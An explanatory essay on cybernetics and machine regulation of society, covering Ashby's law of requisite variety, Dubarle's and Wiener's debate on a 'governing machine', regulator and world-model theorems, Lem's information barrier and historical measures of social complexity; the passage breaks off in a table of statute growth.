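# Machines as regulators of society: complexity, automated control and human agency

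## What does it mean for a machine to regulate a society?

In cybernetics, to regulate a system is to keep chosen variables within set limits despite events that push them out. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room. A government that tries to hold prices, employment or public order steady regulates in the same sense, which is broader than making legal rules. Since the late 1940s, writers have considered whether machines might take over this work. Some have argued that machines will have to, because societies are growing too complex for human minds to regulate.

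The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in *Cybernetics* (1948), after the Greek word for a ship's steersman, and defined it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The argument about society draws mainly on two later authors, W. Ross Ashby and Stanisław Lem. Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist whose *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents a general theory of regulation. It gives the brain and society as examples of systems so large that one can treat them only statistically. Lem (1921–2006), the Polish author of the novel *Solaris*, stated the argument most fully in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a treatise on the future of technology. He thought that machines could regulate whole societies, but that this would be undesirable.

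### Regulators, disturbances and feedback

One of Ashby's stock examples is a water bath whose temperature should stay between 36 and 37 °C. Cold draughts, added water and cold flasks are the disturbances, and the heating machinery that counteracts them is the regulator. Ashby calls temperature an essential variable, meaning one that must stay within limits for an organism to live or an industrial plant to run properly.

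Ashby judges a regulator by how well it blocks the flow of variety from disturbances to the essential variable, such as the temperature of a bath. Variety is the number of distinguishable states something can take, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. A traffic light that shows four combinations of lamps has a variety of four, or 2 bits. Suppose a buyer tests two baths for a day against similar disturbances and then compares their temperature records. The buyer can tell from the worse bath's record when heat or cold arrived, but not from the better bath's record, which is nearly flat.

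The thermostat in the bath reacts to the cold flask only once the temperature has begun to fall, so its information comes from the error it is meant to remove. This loop from the result back to the regulator is feedback. Ashby points out that such a regulator can never be perfect, because if it held the temperature exactly constant, it would have no information to act on. It allows small errors and uses them to prevent large ones. Some regulators can instead act before the damage occurs, as a mouse does when it runs for its hole before the cat strikes.

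A central bank that aims at inflation of, say, 2 per cent a year does the same kind of work as a thermostat, but the economy is harder to regulate. Disturbances include jumps in the oil price, failed harvests and changes in taxes. The regulator is the rate-setting committee together with its staff and models. When inflation runs above the target, the committee raises its interest rate, borrowing becomes more expensive, spending slows and prices rise less quickly, often only after a year or more. Because of that delay, the bank has to forecast errors as well as respond to them, whereas a thermostat only responds. Unlike the water that a thermostat controls, firms and trade unions also read the bank's announcements and set prices and wages by what they expect it to do next.

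A person sets the temperature that a thermostat maintains, and in many countries a law or a finance ministry sets the inflation target that the central bank's committee pursues. Ashby assumes throughout his book that outside considerations have already determined the regulator's goal.

Cyberneticists speak of homeostasis when the regulated variables are those that a system must keep within limits to survive. Body temperature is the usual example. Lem stretches the term much further, treating the history of civilization as a widening of the range within which human beings can hold their conditions steady. The term is harder to apply to a society than to a body because a society has no agreed list of vital variables and, as Lem notes, the goals it sets itself change from one period to the next.

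The last term, the black box, comes from electrical engineering and means a device that people know only by its inputs and outputs. In one of Ashby's cases, someone had to decide whether to repair or scrap a faulty bomb-sight that was secret and sealed, without opening it. A child working a door handle likewise can't see the latch. An observer with a long record of inputs and outputs may learn to predict and steer such a box, but can't work out its exact mechanism from the record, because indefinitely many inner arrangements produce the same behaviour. Central bankers treat much of the economy as a black box. The reverse case will matter more here, in which the regulator is a black box to the people it regulates.

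### Four degrees of handover

"Handing regulation to machines" covers arrangements that have little in common, and much disagreement about the subject comes from confusing them. Using the central bank as an example, we can distinguish four such arrangements.

1. The machine calculates. A program works out the inflation figure, or what a given model implies for next year, and officials decide what to make of it.
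2. The machine advises. The program recommends an interest rate, and nothing happens until the committee votes.
3. The machine decides subject to a human veto. The program sets a rate, which takes effect at a fixed hour unless the committee stops it.
4. The machine decides alone. The rate changes, and nobody has the authority or the time to intervene.

If a machine only advises the committee, the old rate stays in place when the committee does nothing, whereas if the committee has only a veto, the machine's rate takes effect. Practice may also differ from the formal rules. If the members adopt every recommendation without reading it, the bank is further along the scale than its rules imply.

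The scale measures only who selects the response, not how sophisticated the machine is or how important its choices are. Even an ordinary thermostat selects its response without human involvement. The scale also does not show who chose the goal. If a parliament wrote the 2 per cent target into a program that then set interest rates without any human check, people would have chosen the goal but would no longer make any of the decisions about how to reach it.

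### Dubarle's governing machine

The idea of a machine that governs reached newspaper readers about two months after Wiener's book introduced cybernetics. The book came out in both France and the United States on 22 October 1948, because the Paris publisher Hermann had persuaded him to write it. On 28 December, *Le Monde* printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, theologian and logician, under the headline "Vers la machine à gouverner…" ("Towards the governing machine…"). In *La machine à gouverner*, Mathieu Triclot (2010) places the review among the first reactions to the book in the general press. At the time, there were almost no computers in the modern sense anywhere, and none in France.

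Dubarle began with the new calculators, which filled more than a hundred square metres and could find the path of a shell in thirty seconds, a task that took a skilled human calculator at least two days. He then listed other machines, some working and some only planned: one to turn print into sound for the blind, one to search the world's libraries, one to predict where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived, one to run a postal cheque office and one to play chess. All of them, he wrote, gather data, work on a set problem until they solve it and, if need be, carry out the solution. His list spans the four degrees. The trajectory machine calculates, while the cheque-office machine would decide alone, though only in routine matters.

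He then turned to the state. He asked whether one could imagine a machine that collected information on production and markets, then worked out how the situation would most probably develop, given the average psychology of the population and the measures open to a government at that moment. He even asked whether one could imagine a system covering every political decision, either in each of many states or for the whole planet.

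In Dubarle's French text, reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021) by the anti-technology group Pièces et main d'œuvre, the machine makes up for the evident inadequacy of the heads and the customary apparatus of politics. In the English version that Wiener later printed, "the brain" is inadequate when it deals with the machinery of politics. Dubarle was complaining about the leaders and institutions of 1948, a problem that better leaders and institutions might fix. The English sentence reads like a claim about the limits of the human mind, and the later argument depends on that claim.

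Dubarle based his account of how such a machine would rule on game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of choice among rivals. He compared government to a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state with the machine would be the shrewdest player in every part of the game and the only one coordinating all the partial decisions. It could therefore make anyone else choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and it would not need violence to do so because it would play better.

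He then gave two reasons for doubting that any of this was near. The first was the volume of information to collect and process quickly. The second, which he considered the deeper difficulty, was the stability of prediction. Human affairs can be predicted only as probabilities. That alone did not rule the machine out, since anti-aircraft predictors already worked with probabilities. But the rules of the human game also change during play, because players react to each result. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict President Truman's election.

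Dubarle saw only two conditions that would make such a game stable. Either the mass of the players would have to be unaware enough for informed players to exploit them, or people would have to be willing to leave their decisions to one or a few privileged players. On his account, whether a governing machine works depends on the condition of the population as well as on computing power. He feared a world state in which deliberate injustice was required for the statistical happiness of the masses, "a world worse than hell for every clear ...". He suggested that the cybernetics teams recruit some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher. By September 1950 he was less alarmed. As Triclot recounts, he wrote in the journal *Esprit* that month that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

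### Wiener's reply

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) and called it very penetrating, but he disagreed about where the danger lay. In the revised edition, he wrote that the machine was far too crude to gain autonomous control over humanity. He feared instead that one person or a bloc of people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He also feared that political leaders would govern, even without computers, by techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if they had been conceived mechanically.

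Wiener thought this second kind of rule had already arrived. He believed that both sides in the Cold War were applying the theory of games to military and political conflict, and that each therefore had "a sort of machine à gouverner" in operation, made up of a mechanical technique and a machine-like group of men who used it to form policy. To him, bureaus, armies and corporations that use people as cogs were also machines, made of flesh and blood. If a ministry can be a machine in this sense, replacing its clerks with programs may change less than it seems to, and some of the harm that people fear from governing machines may exist before the programs are introduced.

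Part of Wiener's reassurance held only for his own time. He says the machine's great weakness, which "saves us so far" from its domination, was that it could not yet take into account the vast range of probability in human affairs. It could dominate only a society whose members had lost their statistical differences from one another. A machine that could handle more of that range would remove this protection, and Wiener expected machines to learn. He warned that a machine that makes decisions based on what it has learned need not decide as people would have, or in ways they would accept. His worry that people would use machines to control other people depends less on how advanced the technology is, since crude machines can serve that purpose too. In the preface to a later edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener judged that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon".

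### The argument in five steps

Dubarle and Wiener were discussing something that might happen. The argument from complexity is a claim that it will, at least in societies that value their stability:

1. Regulating a system takes a variety of responses to match the variety of its disturbances.
2. The complexity of societies rises, and the variety of their disturbances rises with it.
3. The capacity of human beings to take in information and choose responses is bounded.
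4. Machines can exceed that bound.
5. Societies that want stability will therefore hand regulation to machines.

The claim about variety rests on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a theorem about the minimum range of responses a regulator needs. The claim would fail only if the theorem's conditions did not hold for societies, or if a regulator did not need a separate response to most disturbances. For example, it might block many kinds of disturbance at once, as a tortoise's shell blocks bites and blows, or the limits on the essential variables might be wide enough that many disturbances do not matter.

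The claim about rising complexity would fail only if the number of situations that call for different responses were steady or falling. A society can standardize its people, firms and technologies while adding more of them, and in that case their number is a poor measure of the variety a regulator faces. Complexity might also rise in areas that barely affect the variables anyone is trying to keep stable.

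This step of the argument requires a limit on what people can do together, through offices, markets, professions and elected bodies, and it requires social complexity to reach that limit. A limit on one person's capacity is hard to deny, but it isn't enough. The step fails if organization can keep adding capacity as fast as complexity adds demands.

The claim about machines would be false if faster calculation did not lead to better regulation. The difficulty Dubarle raises about prediction is one example. If people change their behaviour in response to each forecast, a machine may compute far more than any ministry without holding the variables any steadier. The machine may also lack the relevant information, or any means of acting on what it has computed.

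The conclusion can be false even if all four premises are true, because the argument infers what societies will do from what machines can do. Societies that want stability may want other things more, such as a say in their own affairs, and accept some disorder to keep them. They may also have another way to close the gap, such as making themselves simpler to regulate. In addition, "hand regulation to machines" may refer to any of the four degrees. A society that used machines only to calculate and advise would draw on their greater capacity while its officials still made every decision. The strong conclusion that machines will decide alone requires the further premise that people who keep the decision, or even a veto, become the bottleneck that the machine was meant to remove.

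## Must a regulator be as complex as what it regulates?

The argument from complexity starts from the claim that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it meets. Ashby proved a version of this claim in chapter 11 of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. The proof is short, but its implications for governments depend on easily overlooked conditions.

### The law of requisite variety

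Ashby presents regulation as a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. Both can see a table of outcomes. D chooses a row, then R sees that choice and picks a column. The outcome is the entry where the row and column cross. The table below follows Ashby's rules and gives D six moves and R three.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
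| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |
| 4 | d | e | f |
| 5 | e | f | d |
| 6 | f | d | e |

No letter appears twice in the same column, so if R always makes the same response, every change in the disturbance changes the outcome. Suppose the goal is outcome a. R can get a against moves 1, 2 and 3 by answering α, γ and β. This uses the only a in each column, so move 4 must lead to a different outcome. Over all six moves, R can at best limit the outcomes to two letters, such as a and d.

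The general proof works in the same way. Any one outcome appears at most once in each column, so it can serve for at most as many disturbances as there are responses. The number of different outcomes therefore cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. If we measure variety in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

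This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby shortened to "only variety can destroy variety".

Suppose a finance ministry faces 64 kinds of economic shock, which is 6 bits of variety, and has 8 possible responses, which is 3 bits. At least 3 bits of variety will remain, so the economy will end up in one of at least 8 conditions, depending on the shock. With 16 responses, the minimum would fall to 4 conditions, and the ministry would need 64 responses to bring about the same condition every time. Even then it might fail, because the responses might be unsuitable or the ministry might choose badly.

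Ashby stresses that the law does not depend on experiment. It concerns which arrangements are possible in a rectangular table, much as four objects can form a square and three cannot, so no new device could overturn it. Experience can show whether a real system meets the condition that no outcome repeats within a column. Economies often will not meet it, since the same interest rate may lead to the same inflation after two different shocks.

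Ashby covers this case with an extra term. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls by log₂ k bits:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log₂ k − V(responses)

Suppose that, under any given policy, up to four different shocks can produce the same economic result. Then k is 4, and the minimum number of outcomes the ministry can achieve drops from eight to two (from 3 bits to 1), even though the ministry has no new responses.

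### Entropy and the correction channel

Counting treats all shocks alike, although some happen far more often than others. Ashby therefore gives a second proof using entropy, a measure of average uncertainty introduced by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. If the ministry's 64 shocks are equally likely, their entropy is 6 bits. If one shock occurs half the time and the other 63 share the remaining half equally, the entropy is only about 4 bits.

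Write H(D), H(R) and H(E) for the entropies of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, and H(R|D) for the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the disturbance. The joint uncertainty of disturbance and response is the same whichever one we learn first, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). The condition on the columns now becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. It follows that H(D) + H(R|D) is at most H(R) + H(E|R), which in turn is at most H(R) + H(E). Rearranging gives

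H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D)

The last term is zero when the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, and otherwise it raises the minimum. A ministry that often changes its policies for reasons unrelated to the shocks gains nothing from that variety.

*Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1991; first published in 1958) connects this result with a theorem by Shannon about telephone lines and other channels. Shannon proved that a second channel added to correct a noisy message can remove no more noise than the amount of information it can carry. In Ashby's version, the disturbance replaces the noise, the regulator replaces the correction channel, and the message is a constant value, such as a temperature that never changes.

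### The limits of one dictator

On this reading, a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to carry information. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general has ten signallers who each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter, for a total of 576,000 bits a day. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits. Even with perfect intelligence about the enemy, his orders could counter no more than 360,000 bits of enemy manoeuvre a day.

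A regulator may be limited by what it can perceive or by what it can do. A railway signalman in fog does not know where his trains are, while a helmsman with a stuck rudder may see the rocks but cannot steer away from them. A finance ministry has the first problem when its statistics arrive months late, and the second when the law lets it change only one tax.

Ashby applied the limit to dictators. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly described as total, "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more" when considered as regulation. He added that the future would have to test this statement, and that its chief virtue for the moment was its exactness.

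The statement limits how many choices one person can fit to circumstances, but not how much harm a single choice can do. A dictator can impose his will on any matter he takes up, but he can take up only so many, and officials, officers and party members have to make the other choices. Ashby's account of control explains how he can still have enormous power. If a perfect regulator works for a controller, the controller need only name the target to get it, whatever the disturbances. Ashby's proposal for a machine that amplifies intelligence relies on a similar division of labour.

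Ashby advises regulators with a fixed capacity to limit their aims when the system is very large. An economist, for example, has to decide which aspects of the economy to regulate and leave the others alone. Ashby adds that large systems are hard to regulate mainly because they tend to bring more varied disturbances, and that a huge system with few disturbances would be easy to regulate.

### Why regulation by error falls short

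The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator detects each disturbance before it has to respond, which is the most favourable case. A regulator that works by feedback, such as a thermostat, responds only after an error has occurred, so its control can never be perfect.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argue that the entropy of the outcomes can't reach zero when a regulator responds to error, whereas a regulator that senses the causes of trouble can in principle be perfect. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools, but the blood has to cool first. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold, and the response to error serves only as a reserve.

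Governments often have to rely on that reserve. Unemployment figures show a recession only after people have lost their jobs. To act earlier, a government has to predict from present signs what will happen, which seems to require a model of the economy.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant both worked at the University of Illinois. The title of their 1970 paper claims that every good regulator is a model of whatever it regulates. If so, anyone who regulates a society would need a model of it in their head, office or computer.

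Conant and Ashby's theorem is narrower than that. In one of their examples, an airport, the system is everything outside the control tower, including the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks. The regulator is what happens in the tower, and the two together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response to each state of the system.

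The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes makes one response and sometimes another to the same state of the system, and that the two lead to different outcomes. The regulator could shift some probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction made the frequencies of the two outcomes more unequal. That would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can use just one response for each state without loss.

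This is a weak sense of "model". A function can map many states to the same response, so if one response were best in every state, a regulator that always gave it would count as a model while containing no information about the system. The theorem also allows optimal regulators that are not models. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and call such regulators "unnecessarily complex", but their existence contradicts the "every" in the paper's title.

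Low entropy means that outcomes are predictable, not that they are good. By this criterion, a central bank that reliably produced 40 per cent inflation would be an excellent regulator. The proof also assumes that the frequencies of the system's states are fixed, or change slowly, whatever the regulator does. In an economy, however, this year's policy affects which states will occur next year.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the 1970 paper does not strictly prove what its title claims. They also note that artificial life research has produced many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) is more dismissive, arguing that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. A related result in control engineering, the internal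 model principle, also needs strong assumptions. For nonlinear systems, according to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), these include smooth solutions to the regulator's equations and certain kinds of stability. Nobody has shown that a national economy satisfies these assumptions.

Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement. They count an agent as a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable conditions that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. A thermostat that can keep a room between 19 and 25 °C indefinitely would qualify. They then prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensors receive new input. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer, since another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same device. Because the theorem applies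 even to thermostats, we cannot use it to work out how much a regulator of society would have to know.

### What capable agents must know

Recent work in machine learning gives a stronger result for more capable agents. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent could pursue many different goals without having learned how its environment works. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. This is closer to what a planner needs than the 1970 mapping from states to responses.

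Their agents receive goals made of several sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. Two numbers describe an agent's competence: n, the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that it can handle, and δ, the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The researchers question the agent by giving it a choice between two incompatible goals. Its first move reveals which goal it is more likely to achieve, and a series of such choices pins down the probabilities. If p is the true probability of some change in the environment, the error of the estimate is at most

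√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent performs as well as possible on sequences of up to 51 sub-goals, the error for a change that happens half the time is at most 0.1. The error shrinks as the agent becomes able to handle longer sequences. This holds even if the agent's designers didn't build in a model, because the agent's choices contain the information.

However, Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover such information from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it does so perfectly. A device that only reacts from one moment to the next may therefore work well without the model that a planner with many long-term goals needs.

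Rare events are another weak point. For the same agent and a change with a probability of 1 per cent, the error may be as large as 2 percentage points, so the recovered estimate could be anywhere from zero to 3 per cent. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with limited competence need not learn such improbable changes at all. Some of the worst disturbances to society, such as bank panics and wars, are also rare.

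The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and assumes less general competence, so an agent cannot avoid learning about its environment by randomizing its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes "world model" as a loosely defined concept, with uses ranging from learned simulators to systems that predict observations and actions together.

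Richens and colleagues also assume that the probabilities governing the environment stay the same. Dubarle's main doubt about a governing machine was that people change the rules of the game as they play it. A machine that regulated people who were adapting to it would have to keep relearning its model, and the theorem does not guarantee that it could do so fast enough. Even fixed rules may not be enough for good forecasts, since chaotic systems magnify small errors. In *Requisite Complexity*, his commentary on the 1970 paper, Crutchfield lists the inherent difficulty of prediction among the main lessons of twentieth-century mathematics and physics. The need for a model is therefore a difficulty for machines as well as people.

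### Scale and hierarchy

Ashby's law compares a regulator's total variety with that of what it regulates, but a regulator can have enough variety in total and still have it at the wrong scale. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, illustrate this with ants. An army of ants may have more fine-grained variety than its surroundings, yet it can move a large object only if many ants act together, which reduces the number of things they can do separately.

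Their version of the law divides both the regulator and its environment into parts. Each part of the regulator must have a distinct response for every condition that requires one from that part. They show that the regulator must then be at least as complex as its environment at every scale, from the behaviour of single parts to that of the whole. As with Ashby's law, meeting this requirement does not guarantee success.

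Two rooms each have a thermostat that is either on or off. If the thermostats work independently, the pair has 2 bits of complexity at the scale of single rooms and none at the scale of the building. If they always switch together, the pair has 1 bit at each scale. The total across the two scales is 2 bits in both cases, so the pair can gain coordination only by losing independence. Independent thermostats suit rooms whose heating needs vary separately, and linked ones suit rooms that always need heat at the same time.

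Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam apply this to public policy. If each town has its own educational needs, a school policy set entirely by the national government will fit many of them badly, however capable the ministry is. The opposite mistake would be to let each city set its own policy on international trade or on a corporation that operates nationwide. A society has both local and large-scale problems, so neither complete centralization nor complete local freedom will meet the requirement.

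Yaneer Bar-Yam of the New England Complex Systems Institute has also argued that a strict hierarchy limits how complex an organization's coordinated behaviour can be. In such a hierarchy, two departments coordinate only through their common superior, and the whole organization coordinates only through the person at the top, so its coordinated behaviour can't be more complex than what that person can take in and pass on. Suppose a prime minister can settle ten yes-or-no questions between ministries in a day. That allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different joint responses. If the day's events might require more than that, some of the coordination will fail or will have to happen elsewhere.

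Like Ashby's remark about dictators, this argument limits what one person can regulate. An organization may be able to do more by other means. Ten thousand teachers can adapt to ten thousand different classes without asking the prime minister. Ministries can also deal with each other directly or follow shared rules, though they then no longer form a strict hierarchy. Putting a machine at the top would let the organization handle more complexity, but so would sending fewer decisions there.

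### From the law to superhuman regulators

The law of requisite variety rules out regulators that have too few responses. A society would need regulators beyond human capacity only if the variety its regulators must counter exceeded what people can supply together, and the law does not specify either amount for any society. There are also several ways to reduce the variety that regulators need.

Differences between disturbances count only if they call for different responses. If the ministry's 64 shocks need just eight kinds of treatment, its eight responses may be enough. Ashby has an exercise about a ship whose captain can order one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together, these orders can carry about 6.3 bits a second. Since experience shows that these controls are normally sufficient, the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten the ship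 can't normally amount to more than that. The sea is far more complex, but most of its complexity doesn't affect whether the ship arrives safely.

Buffers reduce the requirement further. A grain store protects a city from a bad harvest whether the cause was drought, flood or blight, so the city does not need a separate response to each. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) similarly notes that a solid surface can deflect raindrops without responding to each one. However, a system that does not respond to large shocks may not survive them. A grain store that gets a city through one failed harvest may not get it through five in a row.

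A regulator's responses must match the variety of the disturbances it meets, but its design can be far simpler because standard rules can produce a great variety of responses. Ashby imagines a water bath that meets one of three disturbances each minute: a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object. Over 400 minutes there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of disturbances, or about 634 bits, and perfect regulation requires at least as many possible sequences of responses. A device with three rules, one for each disturbance, can produce them all. A benefits office can likewise handle a million claims with one set of rules, provided the claims are alike in the ways that matter.

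Disturbances that look independent may move together. Ashby calls such regularities constraints and considers finding them the only hope for a regulator that can neither grow nor lower its standards. Twenty economic indicators that can each rise or fall have more than a million possible combinations, but if most of the indicators follow the business cycle, a ministry will face only a small fraction of those combinations.

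A society can also accept looser goals. If any inflation rate between 1 and 3 per cent is acceptable, the ministry's eight remaining outcomes may all fall within that range, leaving it nothing to correct. Ashby calls lowering standards a "somewhat trivial" solution. It is trivial for a thermostat, but how much unemployment or disorder a society should tolerate is one of the main disagreements in politics.

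The law also doesn't require one mind to hold all the necessary variety. The player R in Ashby's table can be a whole organization, with each member responding to a different part of the disturbance. A team of a hundred people may have up to a hundred times the capacity of one person, if its members don't duplicate or undo each other's work. Markets spread regulation over far more people, with nobody in charge. How close real institutions come to that limit is an empirical question, and the answer depends largely on how much of their work must be coordinated across the whole institution.

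The same law applies to machines. A computer that replaced the ministry's staff might recognize shocks sooner and choose among the eight responses more accurately, but with only those eight, at least eight outcomes would remain, however much computing power it had. To lower that minimum, the government would have to give the computer more ways of acting on people, such as more taxes to vary, more prices to set, or the authority to treat individual firms and households differently.

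## Have societies become too complex for people to regulate?

Lem suggested when a society would outgrow its human regulators, which Ashby's law does not specify. In *Summa Technologiae* he predicted that science would run short of people between the mid-1990s and the mid-2030s. He also argued that as technical societies become better protected against nature, they become more vulnerable to their own breakdowns, so they need more and more regulation just to keep going.

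### Lem's information barrier

Lem describes science as a channel that carries information about the world to a civilization. Its capacity is limited, and societies have widened it by recruiting more scientists. But those scientists produce more information, which takes still more scientists to deal with. According to Lem, the number of scientific journals had doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century, reaching about 100,000. At the rate the number of scientists was growing, everyone on Earth would have to be one within about fifty years. Growth would therefore have to slow, which Lem expected to happen thirty to seventy years after he wrote. He called the limit the information barrier, or the "megabyte bomb".

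Lem compared research to a lottery. A group that buys every ticket is certain to win every prize, but a group that buys half of them may win nothing. A civilization without enough scientists to study everything must abandon some fields without knowing which ones it will need. It might protect itself against dangers from space, for example, and be helpless in an epidemic. In the worst case, Lem thought, it could lose control of its own homeostasis. He expected an army of artificial researchers only to postpone the crisis, because their number could not grow forever either.

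Lem estimated that the number of scientists doubles every ten years and the number of discoveries every thirty. Over thirty years, scientists would increase eightfold and discoveries twofold, so discoveries per scientist would halve every fifteen years. Economists have since found a similar decline. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort was rising substantially across various industries, products and firms while research productivity fell sharply. For example, the regular doubling of computer chip density known as Moore's Law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In *The great productivity stagnation*, Warsh quotes their estimate that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years.

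That is close to Lem's fifteen years, but Lem counted discoveries, whereas Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate by the number of researchers. By their measure, a doubling of chip density counts the same whether it adds two thousand transistors or two billion. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why that should be the benchmark. If we counted the transistors added, today's researchers would look far more productive than those of the 1970s.

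The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out that falling research productivity also need not stop progress, because growth can continue as long as research effort rises fast enough to compensate. Lem argued that effort cannot keep rising forever, and his reasoning about falling returns has held up better than his timetable. Researchers still make up well under 1 per cent of the world's population, so the number of people is not what limits research today. Budgets and training matter more, and governments can change both.

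The reasoning is also about discovery, which is only one part of regulation. A central bank, for example, needs new economics only if the economy produces new kinds of shock that the bank's existing methods cannot handle.

### The two sides of homeostasis

Lem also argues that homeostasis makes a developing civilization less sensitive to shocks from outside but more sensitive to failures within. A medieval city needed only water and food, but when Manhattan lost its electricity in 1965, lifts and underground trains stopped. Medicine shows the same pattern. A vaccinated child is protected anywhere, even on a desert island, whereas a patient with a pacemaker depends on a regular supply of batteries.

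Lem concludes that a more complex system needs more overall regulation and can tolerate only smaller fluctuations in its parts. His model is the living body, where blood cells must deliver oxygen to billions of places at once for us to walk or talk. He adds that nature does most of this regulation for us, but that nobody will do it for society.

Electricity grids fit his description well. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and in April 2025 a failure that began in Spain blacked out almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds. Grids have long relied on automatic protection because failures can spread faster than people can respond.

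Failures do less damage in other complex systems. A city with hundreds of independent bakeries loses little when one closes. The sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished complexity from tight coupling in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads from one part to the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can absorb a good deal of confusion. A society worried about breakdowns can therefore loosen the connections between its parts, for example by keeping larger stocks or by building power grids that split into separate islands when something fails. This costs money, but it reduces the need for a faster regulator.

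Some writers expected failures in fragile systems to bring down whole cities. The Italian engineer Roberto Vacca's *coming dark age (revisited)* has chapters on failures of power, traffic, communications and water, and one called "Death of the City of New York". Since the blackout Lem described, New York has had two more major ones, in 1977 and 2003, and recovered from each within a couple of days.

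### Measuring social complexity

Whether complexity is rising depends on how we measure it. The most ambitious attempt to measure it uses Seshat, a database of what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) takes 30 places around the world and codes the societies there at hundred-year intervals, from the beginnings of agriculture to as late as 1900. It combines 51 variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, the size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, types of text and money.

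They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the combination of variables along which cases differ most. A single combination accounted for 77.2 per cent of the variation. Societies with large populations tended to have more officials, better records and more developed money. To test this pattern, the researchers left out one world region at a time and predicted its characteristics from the patterns elsewhere. The median score ranged from 0.91 for North America to 0.08 for Southeast Asia, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

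The scores generally rise over time, but *Evolving the Anthropocene* warns against treating such trends as linear or inevitable, since the long record also contains reversals and extinctions.

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, reanalysed the same data, which they describe as 285 distinct polities observed at 414 points. They looked at the second most important combination of variables, which explains only about 6 per cent of the variation but separates a polity's size from its means of handling information, chiefly writing, texts and money. Small polities at first grow mainly in population and territory. Once they reach what the researchers call the Scale Threshold, writing, texts and money develop faster than size. After they pass an Information Threshold, size again grows faster.

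Japan's Kansai region had almost reached the Information Threshold by about the year 400. By 500 the region had crossed it, and its elite were preparing to register commoners and control them directly. By 600 the dominant clan had greatly enlarged its territory, and the region had a palace, a national treasury and fiscal policies modelled on China's.

The thresholds are the finding most relevant to the argument from complexity, because they suggest that growing societies do run into limits on handling information. But the societies that overcame these limits did so with clerks, ledgers and coins, which allowed more people to share the work. Shin and colleagues also suggest that some unexplained collapses may have happened because a society's information processing lagged behind its size, though they acknowledge that the database is still too small to test this. Their thresholds come mainly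 from visual inspection of averages, and their data stop before industrialization.

For modern societies, the best evidence comes from law. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) compared all the federal statutes in force in the United States and Germany each year from 1994 to 2018. It counted words, structural elements such as chapters and sections, and references from one provision to another.

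| | US, 1994 | US, 2018 | Growth | Germany, 1994 | Germany, 2018 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 14.0 million | 21.2 million | 51% | 4.5 million | 7.4 million | 64% |
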